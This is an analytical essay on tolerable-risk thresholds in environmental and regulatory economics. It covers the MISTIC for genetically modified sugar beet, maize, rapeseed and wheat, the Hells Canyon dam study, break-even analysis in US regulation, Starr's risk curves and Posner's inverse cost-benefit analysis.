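
If the irreversible cost is above the MISTIC, the regulator should postpone the release rather than refuse it permanently. Suppose the cost is 90 and volatility is 20%. Releasing now is worth 15, while keeping the option open is worth about 20. The regulator should therefore wait until W reaches 124, which is 1.45 times the net irreversible cost of 85.

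That would take about 21 years on average, according to a formula in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982). If volatility is 40%, W would have to reach 206, and there is roughly a 36% chance it never will.

### What the number means

The MISTIC is a limit derived from benefits and contains no estimate of the harm. Two bacteria that save farmers the same amount have the same MISTIC, even if one is harmless and the other ruins the soil. Someone still has to judge whether the actual cost is below the limit. That may be easier than pricing the harm, because an ecologist who cannot price a region's soil organisms may still be confident that losing them would cost more than some modest sum.

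Scatasta and colleagues propose the MISTIC for cases where nobody can quantify the irreversible cost. Costs above the MISTIC justify postponement. The paper's abstract reverses this by describing the MISTIC as a bound beyond which postponement would not be optimal.

A deeper problem is that Demont and colleagues derive the rule as if I were known with certainty, even though they call the irreversible costs "highly uncertain". They argue that solving for I makes this uncertainty less relevant. That is true if nobody expects to learn more about the harm and its size is unrelated to the benefits. A regulator who cares only about averages can then replace I with the expected cost, and the MISTIC becomes a limit on that expected cost.

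However, the MISTIC is too high if a delay would reveal something about the harm, because its derivation includes only the value of learning how the benefits develop. In the invented case, the regulator waits 21 years for farmers' savings to grow, and no one needs to study the soil during that time.

In the earlier calculation for the bacterium, the savings were constant and worth $3.3 billion at a 3% discount rate. The hurdle rate is 1 when benefits never fluctuate or grow, so the MISTIC would be the full $3.3 billion. But immediate release was the best choice only if the expected damage was below about $0.5 billion, because five years of research would settle whether the bacterium was dangerous.

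### When the cost is random too

McDonald and Siegel extended the rule to costs that change unpredictably. Their example is a canal through Everglades National Park. The canal's cost includes the recreation visitors would lose, whose value may rise or fall before construction begins. They reasoned that doubling the size of a project should double the value of the option, so the decision must depend on the ratio of benefits to costs.

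Write C for the net irreversible cost, I − R, and suppose it follows its own geometric Brownian motion. Let σ_W and σ_C be the volatilities of the benefits and the cost, and let ρ be the correlation between their random changes. The variance that matters is that of the ratio W/C:

σ² = σ_W² + σ_C² − 2ρσ_Wσ_C

β is now the positive root of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (δ_C − δ_W)β − δ_C = 0

Here δ_W is the required return minus the drift for the benefits, and δ_C is the same difference for the cost. The regulator should release when W/C reaches β/(β − 1). For a fixed cost, σ_C is zero and δ_C equals r, which gives the original equation.

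In the invented case with a benefit volatility of 20%, a fixed cost gives a hurdle rate of 1.45 and a largest tolerable net cost of 69. If the cost instead has a volatility of 30%, no drift and a required return equal to the risk-free rate, and is uncorrelated with the benefits, the hurdle rate rises to 2.19 and the largest tolerable net cost falls to 46. The hurdle rate is 2.64 if the correlation is −0.5, meaning that the cost tends to rise when benefits fall, and 1.72 if it is +0.5. A random cost lowers the hurdle rate below its fixed-cost level only if the correlation exceeds 0.75.

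This extension removes the main attraction of the MISTIC, which is that analysts can use it when nobody has measured the harm. They would now need to know the harm's drift, volatility and correlation with the benefits. Geometric Brownian motion also rules out sudden jumps, but knowledge of a harm often changes abruptly when a study is published or an accident happens.

McDonald and Siegel did solve one case with a jump, in which the benefits suddenly fall to zero, for example because a rival introduces a better product. This risk makes waiting less attractive, so in the invented case, a 5% chance of such a jump each year would reduce the hurdle rate from 1.45 to 1.36 for the same W.

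If R is fixed, doubling both W and I does not double the value of release, so the ratio rule no longer holds exactly. Adkins and Paxson (2018), in *Analytical Solution for the General Two-Factor Investment Model*, study an equivalent problem, in which a firm has a random cash flow, a random investment cost and a fixed operating cost. They find a curve of threshold pairs, which they have to compute numerically, instead of a single hurdle rate. They also find that greater volatility does not always make the option more valuable. The ratio rule should be a good approximation for crops, where R is small compared with W, but it could mislead for a technology whose main benefit is to prevent lasting harm.

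### When benefits return to a normal level

Under geometric Brownian motion, benefits can move indefinitely far from their starting value. Metcalf and Hassett (1995), in *Investment Under Alternative Return Assumptions*, note the objection that this implies firms can earn infinite profits. In many markets, high prices attract new supply, which pushes prices back down. A mean-reverting process, which tends to return to a long-run level, is more plausible in such markets.

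Under geometric Brownian motion with a volatility of 20%, the standard deviation of the logarithm of W is 100% after 25 years. If W instead reverts towards its long-run level, closing half of any gap in five years, the standard deviation settles at about 38%. Mean reversion makes benefits less likely to collapse and stay low, so waiting offers less protection and the hurdle rate is usually lower. Demont and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their choice of geometric Brownian motion produces a lower MISTIC than mean reversion would.

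Metcalf and Hassett found that cumulative investment was generally about the same whether benefits followed geometric Brownian motion or a mean-reverting process. Under mean reversion, firms invest at a lower level of benefits, but benefits reach high levels less often, and these two effects roughly cancel. *The effect of mean reversion on investment under uncertainty* finds instead that mean reversion can raise or lower investment, and that geometric Brownian motion is generally a poor substitute for it.

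Neither finding is conclusive for the MISTIC, which depends only on the level of benefits that triggers release, not on how often benefits reach it, so nothing cancels the first effect. An analyst also has to recompute W. If the estimate of benefits comes from an unusually good year, mean reversion implies that benefits will fall, which lowers W and may outweigh the effect of the lower hurdle rate.

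### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer should start with the data used to estimate volatility. The gross margin on sugar beet depends on the weather, sugar prices and subsidies, while the gain from a weedkiller-tolerant variety depends largely on the cost of weeding, so the two may fluctuate by very different amounts. Averaging margins across regions also hides fluctuations. The hurdle rate was 1.04 when Demont and colleagues used combined margins for the whole European Union, compared with 1.67 when they averaged the rates of individual countries.

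The drift is particularly uncertain when the record is short. With 22 yearly changes and a volatility of 20%, the standard error of the average change is about 4 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a drift of 3% from one of 0% or 6%. In the invented case, changing the drift from 3% to 0% would raise the MISTIC from 74 to 83, and changing it to 6% would lower the MISTIC to 57.

The estimate of W deserves at least as much attention as the hurdle rate. Scatasta and colleagues tested how their result for maize in France depended on the supply elasticity, which measures how strongly production responds to price. Reducing it from 0.77 to 0.1, the bottom of the range in the literature, cut the MISTIC by about 80%. They also report that halving the hurdle rate would double the MISTIC, but half of their hurdle rate of 1.35 is below 1, and the formula cannot give a value below 1.

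Adoption curves for unreleased technologies are estimated by analogy with technologies already in use. Demont and colleagues assumed that farmers would eventually grow their beet on 75% of the land, and that adoption would proceed half as fast as it did for weedkiller-tolerant soybeans in the United States. At a discount rate of 10.5%, the discounted average of adoption is then 54% of its eventual level. At the full American speed it would be 72%, which would raise W by about a third.

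In *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs) and other Benefits*, Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen (2007) assumed adoption ceilings of 30% and 40% for maize and averaged their results over 5,000 simulated adoption speeds. A reviewer should also check whether the analyst has modelled growth consistently, because the adoption curve eventually levels off, while the hurdle rate is calculated as if W keeps the same drift forever.

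A lower discount rate raises W, which increases the MISTIC, but it also raises the hurdle rate, which reduces the MISTIC. Suppose the benefits start at 7.5 a year and grow at 3%. At a discount rate of 10.5%, W is 100 and the hurdle rate is 1.45, so W contributes 69 to the MISTIC. At a discount rate of 7.5%, W is 167 and the hurdle rate is 1.92, so W contributes 87.

The required return should also depend on volatility. Demont and colleagues give a formula in which the risk premium, μ − r, is proportional to volatility, but they use 10.5% for every country even though volatility differs between them. In the invented case, doubling volatility to 40% would double the premium and raise the required return to 16.5%. The hurdle rate would fall from 2.42 to 1.73, which by itself would make the limit more permissive. But the higher discount rate would also reduce W to 56, so the part of the MISTIC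 that comes from W would fall from 41 to 32.

Published MISTICs are often yearly amounts. Demont and colleagues multiply each present value by μ to convert it into an equal yearly payment that continues forever. The formula works with yearly amounts or present values, as long as W, R and I* are all in the same form. If μ is 10.5%, a yearly MISTIC of 74 is equivalent to a single loss of about 700 today, so a one-off loss of 500 would be within the limit even though it exceeds 74.

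The conversion also applies an investor's discount rate to ecological damage. If the regulator instead discounts that damage at 3%, a loss of 74 a year forever has a present value of about 2,460, more than three times the limit. At that rate, the largest tolerable yearly loss would be 21.

A reviewer should also check whether the analyst has correctly classified costs as reversible or irreversible. A harm that nature eventually repairs can still impose an irreversible cost. In one of Demont and colleagues' examples, an insect becomes resistant to a crop's built-in insecticide for three years, then becomes vulnerable again. The episode causes an unrecoverable loss of €1,600 in present value, and waiting a year to learn the crop's value is better than planting it immediately. Conversely, the analyst should subtract a social cost when calculating W if that cost would stop with the technology,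 such as harm to honeybees from a pesticide that a government could later ban. Demont and colleagues counted only growers' gains in their estimate for sugar beet, so any such cost would lower their W.

Finally, the benefits and the harm may not be independent. As more farmers use the bacterium, the savings grow, and it may spread from more places. But if a single release is enough for it to spread everywhere, the harm is the same however few farmers use it, and a MISTIC expressed per hectare is misleading. The harm could also destroy the benefits, for example by making the soil less fertile. The cost is then highest when the benefits are lowest, so a MISTIC calculated as if the two were unrelated is too high.

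## Results for genetically modified crops

Economists have used the MISTIC mainly to judge whether the European Union was right to hold back genetically modified crops. After calculating this limit, they still had to judge whether the unmeasured harm exceeded it.

### Sugar beet and the one-euro threshold

Weeds can destroy an entire crop of sugar beet, so growers spray a mixture of weedkillers. Demont and colleagues studied beet genetically modified to survive glyphosate or glufosinate, either of which kills a wide range of weeds on its own. A major fear was that hybrids between this beet and its wild relatives would invade farm fields.

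Demont and colleagues considered the decision as the EU would have faced it in 1995, a year before American farmers first planted such crops commercially. They modelled the sugar market over five seasons, with 14 regions in the EU and two covering the rest of the world. EU policy fixed the domestic price of sugar, so consumers would gain nothing and growers would receive all the estimated reversible benefits. The table gives yearly results for selected countries. The EU row uses the average national hurdle rate, weighted by beet area.

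| | Reversible benefits per hectare | Hurdle rate | MISTIC per hectare | MISTIC per household | MISTIC per beet grower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | €179 | 1.25 | €145 | €1.09 | €737 |
| Germany | €179 | 1.36 | €134 | €0.75 | €527 |
| United Kingdom | €127 | 1.76 | €74 | €0.24 | €461 |
| Spain | €252 | 2.10 | €121 | €0.48 | €260 |
| Finland | €251 | 3.69 | €69 | €0.46 | €249 |
| EU | €199 | 1.67 | €121 | €0.69 | €369 |

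Finnish growers would gain 40% more per hectare than French growers, but Finland's limit is less than half of France's because its hurdle rate is about three times as high. Across the EU, the limit is €103 million a year. Keeping the beet off the market would mean giving up about €169 million a year in benefits.

These figures come from a 2003 conference paper. In the abstract of the 2004 journal version, Demont and colleagues again put the forgone benefits at €169 million and conclude that the EU was right to wait if the average household valued the possible harm at €1 a year or more. A later book chapter by Demont and colleagues repeats the journal's country results, which match those in the table.

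However, rounding the threshold to €1 hides how much it depends on the hurdle rate. A limit of €103 million is €0.69 per household. Demont and colleagues also report €1.10, using the hurdle rate of 1.04 from combined EU margins, which they consider less realistic. Without a hurdle rate, the benefits are about €1.14 per household. If the harm were worth €0.90 per household, the EU should therefore postpone releasing the beet, even though releasing it immediately would be better than banning it forever.

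The estimates also changed greatly when economists revisited them. Dillen, Tollens and Wesseler (2010) used a revised version of the same market model, starting in 2006, in their draft conference paper *The Barroso Proposal of Nationalizing GM Approval*. They put Germany's limit at €14 per hectare under the old sugar policy, about a tenth of the earlier figure. Their hurdle rates were generally lower than before because they estimated volatility from the projected gains of the new beet instead of past margins on ordinary beet. The EU's sugar policy reform then brought the hurdle rates close to 1 and raised the limit in most countries.

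### Opposite conclusions about maize

Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen (2007), in *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs)*, studied maize that tolerates weedkiller and Bt maize, which produces its own insecticide against the European corn borer, a moth whose larvae tunnel into the plant. They used a 2004 field trial in the south of France, which implied that Bt maize reduces production costs by 24%, and published estimates, which implied a 12% reduction for weedkiller-tolerant maize.

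For Bt maize, the limit ranged from about €2 million a year in Portugal to €54 million in France. For weedkiller-tolerant maize, it ranged from about €20,000 in Belgium to €26 million in France. In every country, the limit was less than €1 a year per person but much higher per farm.

Wesseler and colleagues saw a good argument for immediate release, because the national totals were many times the environmental damage that the crops would prevent. But they expected consumers to be willing to pay more than €1 a year to avoid the crops, which they considered a good reason to wait.

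A year earlier, Scatasta, Wesseler and Demont (2006), in *Did the Economic Conditions for Bt-maize in the EU Improve*, had used the same field trial and found only "a strong economic argument for prohibiting" immediate release. They put France's limit at €16.5 million, less than a third of the later figure, mostly because they estimated benefits of about €22 million a year, compared with €62 million in the later paper.

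The evidence on benefits was thin in both papers. Scatasta and colleagues compared the average of eight ordinary plots with the average of three Bt plots, after protesters had destroyed a fourth Bt plot. They then applied the result to Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain as well as France.

Price support for maize also raised the limit. For the EU as a whole, Scatasta and colleagues calculated €61 million a year with price support and €34 million without it. Price support makes each extra tonne worth more to the farmer, but part of that value comes from taxpayers or from buyers who pay higher prices. That part is not a net gain to society, so using the higher limit would allow more ecological harm simply because the EU subsidised the crop.

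The sugar beet studies contain the same contradiction. In the conference paper, Demont and colleagues doubted that households would accept the perceived loss of biodiversity for less than €1 a year. In the book chapter, they used the same results to question whether the environmental cost would reach the limit. The conclusions differ because they guessed the actual harm in different ways.

### Comparison with pesticide damage

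The argument for release is based on comparing the limit with the irreversible benefits of avoiding pesticide and carbon dioxide damage. For sugar beet, the limit is 76 times as large as these benefits. For Bt maize, Wesseler and colleagues found that it is at least 72 times as large in every country. They reason that the crops and the pesticides they replace affect health and the environment in similar ways, so the crops are unlikely to do that much more damage than they prevent.

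That ratio is a poor measure of safety, because it rises as the crop's environmental benefits fall. In the French trial, Bt maize needed only 0.035 kilograms less insecticide per hectare, which avoids about 2 cents of damage at the value Wesseler and colleagues used. Nearly all the remaining benefit comes from burning about three litres less diesel. If the maize had saved no insecticide or fuel, the ratio would have been infinite, and the crop would have counted as perfectly safe by this measure.

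Dillen and colleagues found that switching to genetically modified beet would increase weedkiller use in some countries, because growers of ordinary beet had become more efficient. In some cases the estimated irreversible benefit was negative, so comparing the limit with it would make no sense.

A better test is how much pesticide it would take to reach the limit. At €0.69 of lasting damage per kilogram of active ingredient, it would take about 175 kilograms per hectare a year to reach the EU's limit of €121 per hectare. At €0.88, the highest estimate Demont and colleagues cite, it would take about 138 kilograms. For most of the countries they studied, they assumed that growers of the new beet would spray about six litres of glyphosate product per hectare. If the beet's harm resembles pesticide damage, it is therefore very unlikely to exceed the limit.

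But this reasoning does not apply to a gene that establishes itself in wild plants, because the gene could keep spreading after farmers stopped growing the beet. The MISTIC is most useful when the harm is limited in size and people have already valued a similar one, and neither is true of the harm from the soil bacterium.

### Comparison with willingness to pay

The argument for waiting rests on comparing the limit with what people would pay to avoid the crop. In principle, what they would pay covers harms unlike pesticide damage, including the loss of wild plants that people value but never use. If the average household would pay €1 a year to avoid the beet's lasting effects, the EU's roughly 149 million households would together pay €149 million, well above the limit of €103 million.

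Surveys that measure those effects are hard to find. Wesseler and colleagues cite a study by Chern and colleagues of consumers' willingness to pay for genetically modified vegetable oil and salmon. But someone may pay extra to avoid eating modified salmon without caring whether a farmer grows modified maize. Scatasta and colleagues note that about 80% of the EU's maize feeds animals. Labels could also let people avoid modified food without a ban on growing the crop.

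People who object to genetic modification in general would probably give much the same answer whichever crop they were asked about. If a household would pay €3 a year to keep all modified crops out of the EU, an analyst who compared the full €3 with the limit for beet, and then with the limit for maize, would count the same objection twice. Wree and Sauer (2016), in *Genetically Modified Herbicide Resistant Rapeseed in Germany*, point out that the limits for individual crops are small and that a broader assessment should add them together.

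A survey designed for this purpose would describe the possible lasting effects of growing one crop and tell people they could still buy labelled food made without it. It would then ask what they would pay to prevent those effects. Without such evidence, these studies do not show that the harm exceeds the limit.

### Per household or per farm

The sugar beet study's limits of €0.69 per household and €369 per grower are the same €103 million divided by the number of households and the number of growers. Dividing both the limit and the harm by the same number cannot change the decision. A harm of €1 per household is also about €535 per grower, so it exceeds the limit either way. Dividing only the limit is a mistake, because the same total then looks too small to justify any risk at €0.69 and generous at €369.

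Demont and colleagues calculated the figure per grower as if the harm stayed on the farm, where growers could weigh it against their own gains. But pollen crosses farm boundaries, so other people would bear part of the harm.

Scatasta and colleagues show how a change in the number of farms can make a crop seem more acceptable. Between 1995 and 2004, the EU's limit for Bt maize rose only slightly, from €57 million to €61 million a year. The limit per household stayed at €0.39, but the limit per farm rose from €66 to €104, mainly because fewer farms were growing maize. Scatasta and colleagues conclude that the situation had become more favourable to the crop at the farm level. However, the number of farms does not show whether the harm to the rest of society is tolerable.

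Comparing households with farms shows who gains and who bears the risk. Wesseler and colleagues observe that maize farmers would receive all the benefits, so releasing genetically modified crops would not leave every citizen better off. They treat labels and rules for keeping modified and ordinary crops apart as compensation for people who worry about the modified crops. They therefore call the EU's decision to wait for such rules wise, even though they estimate that the delay cost France about €310 million over five years.

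Dillen and colleagues also use the limit per adult to predict how countries would vote on the new beet, assuming that citizens with a higher limit are more likely to support approval. The limits ranged from €0.06 to €1.32 a year, and they conclude that the EU was right not to release the beet immediately. But most citizens do not grow beet, so expressing growers' gains as an amount per voter does not give most voters any of the money or a reason to accept the risk.

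### Rapeseed and wheat

Comparisons between limits need to account for the period covered as well as the number of people. For weedkiller-tolerant rapeseed in Germany, Wree and Sauer calculated a limit of €1.1 billion, or €27.64 per household, as a single present value for all future years. At their 8.19% discount rate, this equals about €2.26 per household a year, or three times Germany's yearly limit of €0.75 per household for sugar beet. Without this conversion, the rapeseed limit would look about 37 times as large as the beet limit.

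About half of the rapeseed limit depends on the assumption that the new variety would raise yields by 10%. Without it, the limit falls from €13.80 to €7.28 per citizen. Wree and Sauer consider the lower figure realistic because German yields are already high.

They also misreport some figures. They give €169 million as the MISTIC for sugar beet, although that is the yearly benefit forgone. For rapeseed, they put the benefits forgone in 2013 at about €416,000, but their own figures for yearly benefits per hectare and total area imply about €420 million.

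A limit also depends on what farmers would grow instead, so an analyst should compare both the benefits and the harms of a genetically modified crop with that alternative. In 2012, a seed company introduced Clearfield rapeseed in Germany. Wree and Sauer describe it as a conventionally bred variety with very similar agronomic characteristics, but they estimate the genetically modified crop's benefits by comparing it with ordinary rapeseed grown on ploughed land. If farmers can already use Clearfield, the genetically modified variety probably adds less benefit, and also less harm from weeds becoming resistant to weedkiller.

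*High-Yielding Genetically Modified Wheat in Germany*, by Wree and Sauer, assesses a wheat that no one had yet grown commercially, so its benefits are even less certain. In small plots in semi-controlled glasshouses, the wheat yielded 28% more grain than the original variety. Wree and Sauer considered one scenario in which farmers harvest more from the same land, and two in which they produce the same amount on about 22% less land and either leave the freed land uncultivated or plant legumes on it. The limit ranged from €7.75 to €12.78 per citizen. Before using any of these figures, a regulator would need to know whether the wheat yields as much in an ordinary field.

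## Other ways to infer a tolerable risk from benefits or spending

The crop studies started from farmers' gains and worked backwards to the largest harm those gains could justify. Analysts have also worked backwards from the value of a dam, the cost of a regulation, the dangers people already live with, and the money governments spend on prevention. Each approach lets the analyst avoid measuring something by making an assumption instead.

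### The first-year value of Hells Canyon

Hells Canyon, on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon, is the deepest gorge in North America. In the 1960s, power companies wanted to dam it at a site called High Mountain Sheep. The Supreme Court told the Federal Power Commission, which licensed dams, to consider whether any dam there would be in the public interest.

John Krutilla, an economist who testified to the commission, could estimate the value of the dam but not the value of everything it would destroy. In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) therefore asked how much the undammed canyon would have to be worth in the first year to outweigh the dam.

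The answer depends on how the two values change over time. A dam's benefit is the amount it saves compared with the cheapest other source of electricity, so it shrinks as other power stations improve. But nobody can build another canyon, so its value should rise as more people with higher incomes want to visit. If the canyon's yearly benefit grows at a rate α and the discount rate is i, the first-year value it needs is

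b* = PV(dam) / Σ [(1 + α)ᵗ / (1 + i)ᵗ]

The top line is the present value of the dam, and the bottom line is the present value of a canyon benefit that starts at about $1 a year and grows.

In their main case, Fisher and colleagues used a discount rate of 9% and assumed that rival power stations would improve 4% a year, which made the dam worth $13,809,000. They also assumed that the amount people would pay for a visit to the canyon would rise 5% a year. Demand for visits would grow 10% a year at first, slowing to the rate of population growth by year 50, but the canyon would reach its visitor capacity in year 20.

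Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, calculated that each dollar of first-year benefit had a present value of $172.35. Dividing $13,809,000 by $172.35 gives a threshold of $80,122 in first-year benefit.

They then added up the losses they could price. With the dam, anglers would lose 84,000 days of fishing a year, worth $420,000 at $5 a day, and big-game hunters would lose 7,000 days, worth $175,000 at $25 a day. Lost bird hunting and poorer hunting for those who remained added $300,000. The total was $895,000, about eleven times the threshold, so they did not need to price the loss of migratory fish outside the area or of the canyon's rare geology and ecology.

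A conventional analysis would have compared the $895,000 with the dam's average benefit of $2.9 million a year and favoured the dam. Most of the difference comes from the assumed growth in the canyon's value. If the canyon's benefits had stayed constant forever, they would have needed to be about $1.24 million a year to match the dam, more than the losses Krutilla and Cicchetti could price.

The case for preserving the canyon does not depend on its defenders' assumption of rapid growth in demand for wilderness, which a critic could question. With benefits of $895,000 in the first year, preservation outweighs the dam if those benefits grow indefinitely by about 2.4% a year, a much slower rate than the defenders assumed.

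The other assumptions matter less. Rival power stations already cost almost as little as the dam, so ignoring progress in them would roughly double the dam's net value, but this would raise the threshold only to about $160,000. Nobody had studied demand for each activity, so the values per day were rough judgments, but they could all have been 90% too high without changing the result.

Fisher and colleagues also checked that decades of compound growth had not produced absurd results. At the end of the period, the implied price of a visit was the same share of average income as a $10 fee would have been when they wrote.

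If the priced losses exceed the threshold, the canyon is worth keeping whatever the other losses are worth. A shortfall does not justify the dam, because the unpriced losses might still make up the difference.

### Break-even analysis in American regulation

US agencies often know much more about what a rule will cost than about what it will achieve. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* cites a study of education regulations in which 71% of the analyses gave costs in dollars but only 4% did so for benefits. Break-even analysis starts from the known cost and finds how large the benefit would have to be to equal it.

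Suppose a food-safety rule would cost companies $40 million a year, and each case of food poisoning costs society $4,000. The rule breaks even if it prevents 10,000 cases a year. If the foods it covers cause 200,000 cases a year, it must prevent 5% of them. The analyst then compares that 5% with the results of similar rules elsewhere. If those rules have prevented 10% to 30% of cases, this one is worth adopting. If they have prevented anywhere from 1% to 30%, the analyst cannot tell from this calculation whether it is.

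The same method works when the missing number is the probability of a disaster. If a rule costs C a year and would eliminate the risk of a loss L, the break-even annual probability is C/L. For example, a rule that costs $40 million a year and would eliminate the risk of a $10 billion disaster breaks even if the probability of the disaster is 0.4% a year. If the rule would only halve the risk, the original probability would have to be 0.8% a year for the rule to break even.

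The Food and Drug Administration used break-even analysis for a 2015 rule that required food companies to adopt preventive controls. The agency could not predict how many outbreaks and deliberate contaminations the rule would prevent because they are sporadic, so it identified how effective the rule would need to be to justify its cost. The Regulatory Review describes this approach as a good match for the problem.

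Pricing the harm was part of the difficulty in the Justice Department's 2012 rule on prison rape. The legal scholar Daniel Farber (2014) reports in *Breaking Bad?* that the analysis valued preventing the forcible rape of an adult prisoner at $310,000 or $480,000. To break even, the standards would therefore have to prevent 100 such rapes a year at the lower value, or about 65 at the higher one, for every $31 million they cost annually.

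Farber sees no reason for confidence in either figure. The figures imply that a person would accept an extra 1-in-100 chance each year of being raped at work for about $4,000 more in pay.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB's guidance for these analyses, has applied again since January 2025. *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025) describes this change and reports that, when it was written, the Trump administration had left in place the similar 2023 revision of Circular A-94, which covers government spending. A reviewer should therefore check which circular and version an analysis follows.

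The 2003 circular recommends break-even analysis, which it calls "threshold analysis", as one aid to a decision. Cass Sunstein, who oversaw regulatory review in President Obama's first term, went further in a 2014 lecture. As Farber reads him, Sunstein would have agencies decide by break-even analysis in nearly every case where they cannot fully quantify costs and benefits.

Sunstein's defence is that an agency may be able to bound a benefit that it cannot estimate precisely. If even the lowest plausible benefit exceeds the cost, the agency should adopt the rule, and if even the highest falls short, it should not. Where there are no direct bounds, he suggests comparing the benefit with something that already has a price. For example, he thinks it would be extravagant to value the dignity that wheelchair access protects more highly than a statistical life, then priced at about $9 million.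 He argues that putting numbers on consequences makes officials less likely to rely on anecdotes, dogma or lobbying.

Farber replies that these comparisons can mix up different things. The value of a statistical life comes from the extra pay workers demand for small risks, whereas the value of wheelchair access may include what millions of people would give for a fairer society. He uses a water quality example to show how easily intuition can mislead. If keeping a gallon of a pollutant out of a lake is worth 25 cents, then stopping ten factories from each discharging 12,000 gallons a day is worth about $11 million a year. A modest improvement in water quality can therefore be worth more than a statistical life.

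Farber also warns that agencies may ignore unlikely disasters. Suppose a rule costs $50 million and has a 95% chance of preventing $10 million of harm and a 5% chance of preventing $2 billion. It will probably prevent less harm than it costs, but its average benefit is about $110 million. An agency that asks only whether the harm prevented is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point would wrongly reject the rule. Sunstein's method can avoid this error because it allows agencies to put bounds on the expected benefit.

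Passing the test also does not show that a rule is the best one available. The prison-rape standards passed so easily that several commentators urged the Justice Department to make them stricter. The department declined, partly because some states might not fully comply with stricter standards. Farber points out that those states would also avoid the costs of complying. The department should have compared the added benefits of stricter standards with their added costs.

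Farber suggests surveying a representative sample of the public about what they would pay for benefits that have no market price. He notes that an official who compares such benefits by intuition is in effect running the same survey with a very small sample. His criticisms are good reasons to do break-even analysis carefully, but an agency still has to make the comparison, since approving or rejecting a rule implies some judgment about whether its benefits are worth the cost.

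### Risks people already bear

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident records to estimate the level of risk that society accepts. He assumed that society had reached, through trial, error and correction, an acceptable balance between the benefits of technology and accidental deaths. If so, the risks people already bear for a given benefit show how much risk they would accept from a new technology that offered the same benefit.

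The analyst estimates the death rate and the yearly benefit per person, in dollars, for a range of activities, then fits one curve to voluntary activities, such as skiing, and another to involuntary ones, such as using electricity. The curve for the relevant group gives a tolerable death rate for any new technology whose benefit someone can estimate.

Starr reported that the acceptable risk R was roughly proportional to the cube of the benefit B:

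R = kB³

Here k is a constant for each group of activities. Under this rule, people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr also reported that the public would accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. He added that people seemed to judge other risks against the risk of death from disease.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8, so doubling the benefit would multiply the accepted risk by about 3.5. For involuntary activities the exponent was about 6, so doubling the benefit would multiply it by about 64. The involuntary curve was fitted to only three points, because Otway and Cohen dropped natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. The two curves cross, so there is no fixed ratio between acceptable voluntary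 and involuntary risks.

The benefit estimates were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, based on how much national income might fall without it. Otway and Cohen noted that dividing the output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries by the population gives only about $100. Under the cube rule, a tenfold difference in benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary activities.

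Starr had also found the cube rule in miners' wages, but he treated the whole wage as a reward for danger. Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour, about what miners earned for the basic work, and found that the remaining pay rose roughly in proportion to the risk.

In Starr's defence, accident records reflect what people did, which may be better evidence than what they tell an interviewer. He also presented his results cautiously and warned that authorities or dogma could influence which risks the public accepts. Otway and Cohen thought his caveats were proper and were more concerned about readers who treated his curves as laws of behaviour. Still, a record of deaths cannot show whether people knew the risk or thought it acceptable.

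In 1978, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The respondents also said how much safer each would have to be, or how much riskier it could be, to be acceptable. They saw little relation between existing risks and benefits and considered most of the risks too high, but the risks they said they would accept rose with the benefits.

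These answers support part of Starr's theory. People seem willing to accept more risk for a larger benefit, but that does not mean they find current risks acceptable. Their judgments also depended on how much they dreaded a hazard and how uncertain it seemed. A technology could therefore be unacceptable even if it caused the same number of deaths as an existing one and brought the same benefit.

Members of a civic group may not represent the public, and people answering a survey can ask for more safety without having to pay for it. When other researchers repeated the survey almost 40 years later with a more diverse group of Americans, the ranking of perceived risks was nearly the same. This suggests that the original results did not depend on the group surveyed, but it is not evidence that people would pay for the safety they asked for. A better survey would include what each reduction in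 risk would cost the respondent.

Starr's curves would be of little use for the soil bacterium even if they were accurate, because they measure only deaths and the main concern is ecological damage. They also apply to one technology at a time, so if regulators allow each new technology to be as dangerous as existing ones that offer the same benefit, the total danger rises with every approval.

### Probabilities implied by spending

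Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, proposed working backwards from public spending in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). His inverse cost-benefit analysis runs the usual expected-loss calculation in reverse, dividing spending on prevention, S, by the loss, L, to find the probability that the spending implies:

p = S/L

For example, if a government spends $1 billion a year to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion, the implied probability is 1% a year. The government may be spending too little if scientists think the probability is 10%, and is probably spending too much if they think it is 0.01%.

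The main difficulty is that the right amount to spend depends on what the next dollar would achieve. Suppose the catastrophe is a pandemic with a 10% chance each year, and a $1 billion vaccine programme would reduce that chance to 0.5%. If no other measure would reduce it further, $1 billion is the right amount to spend, even though the implied probability of 1% is a tenth of the original risk and twice the remaining risk.

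In general, let p(S) be the probability of catastrophe when the government spends S. The government should minimise the sum of its spending and the expected loss, S + p(S)L. At the best level of spending,

−p′(S)L = 1

This means the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Whether this holds depends on how quickly spending reduces the probability, which S/L does not measure.

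The ratio S/L is still a lower limit on p(0), the probability before any spending. A government that spends sensibly will not pay more than the total reduction in expected loss, so S is at most [p(0) − p(S)]L, and p(0) must therefore be at least S/L. In the example, a government that thought the original risk was below 1% a year could not justify spending $1 billion. But the ratio gives no upper limit. A government that spends nothing to prevent a supervolcano from erupting may consider the risk negligible, or it may know of no useful way to spend the money.

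There is also little reason to expect government spending to reflect careful estimates of risk. Livermore argues that US agencies set their priorities in response to courts, Congress, the White House, interest groups and highly publicised accidents, and that this is very unlikely to allocate resources rationally. The figure obtained by dividing an agency's budget by a possible loss may therefore reflect politics more than the hazard.

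Posner would reply that the result is only a clue. If the implied probability is far from the scientific estimate, the programme deserves a closer look, whether or not its current budget is rational. That is a reasonable use of the method, but it requires a separate estimate of the probability. Without one, the analyst has to trust the budget.

### How to notice a failed assumption

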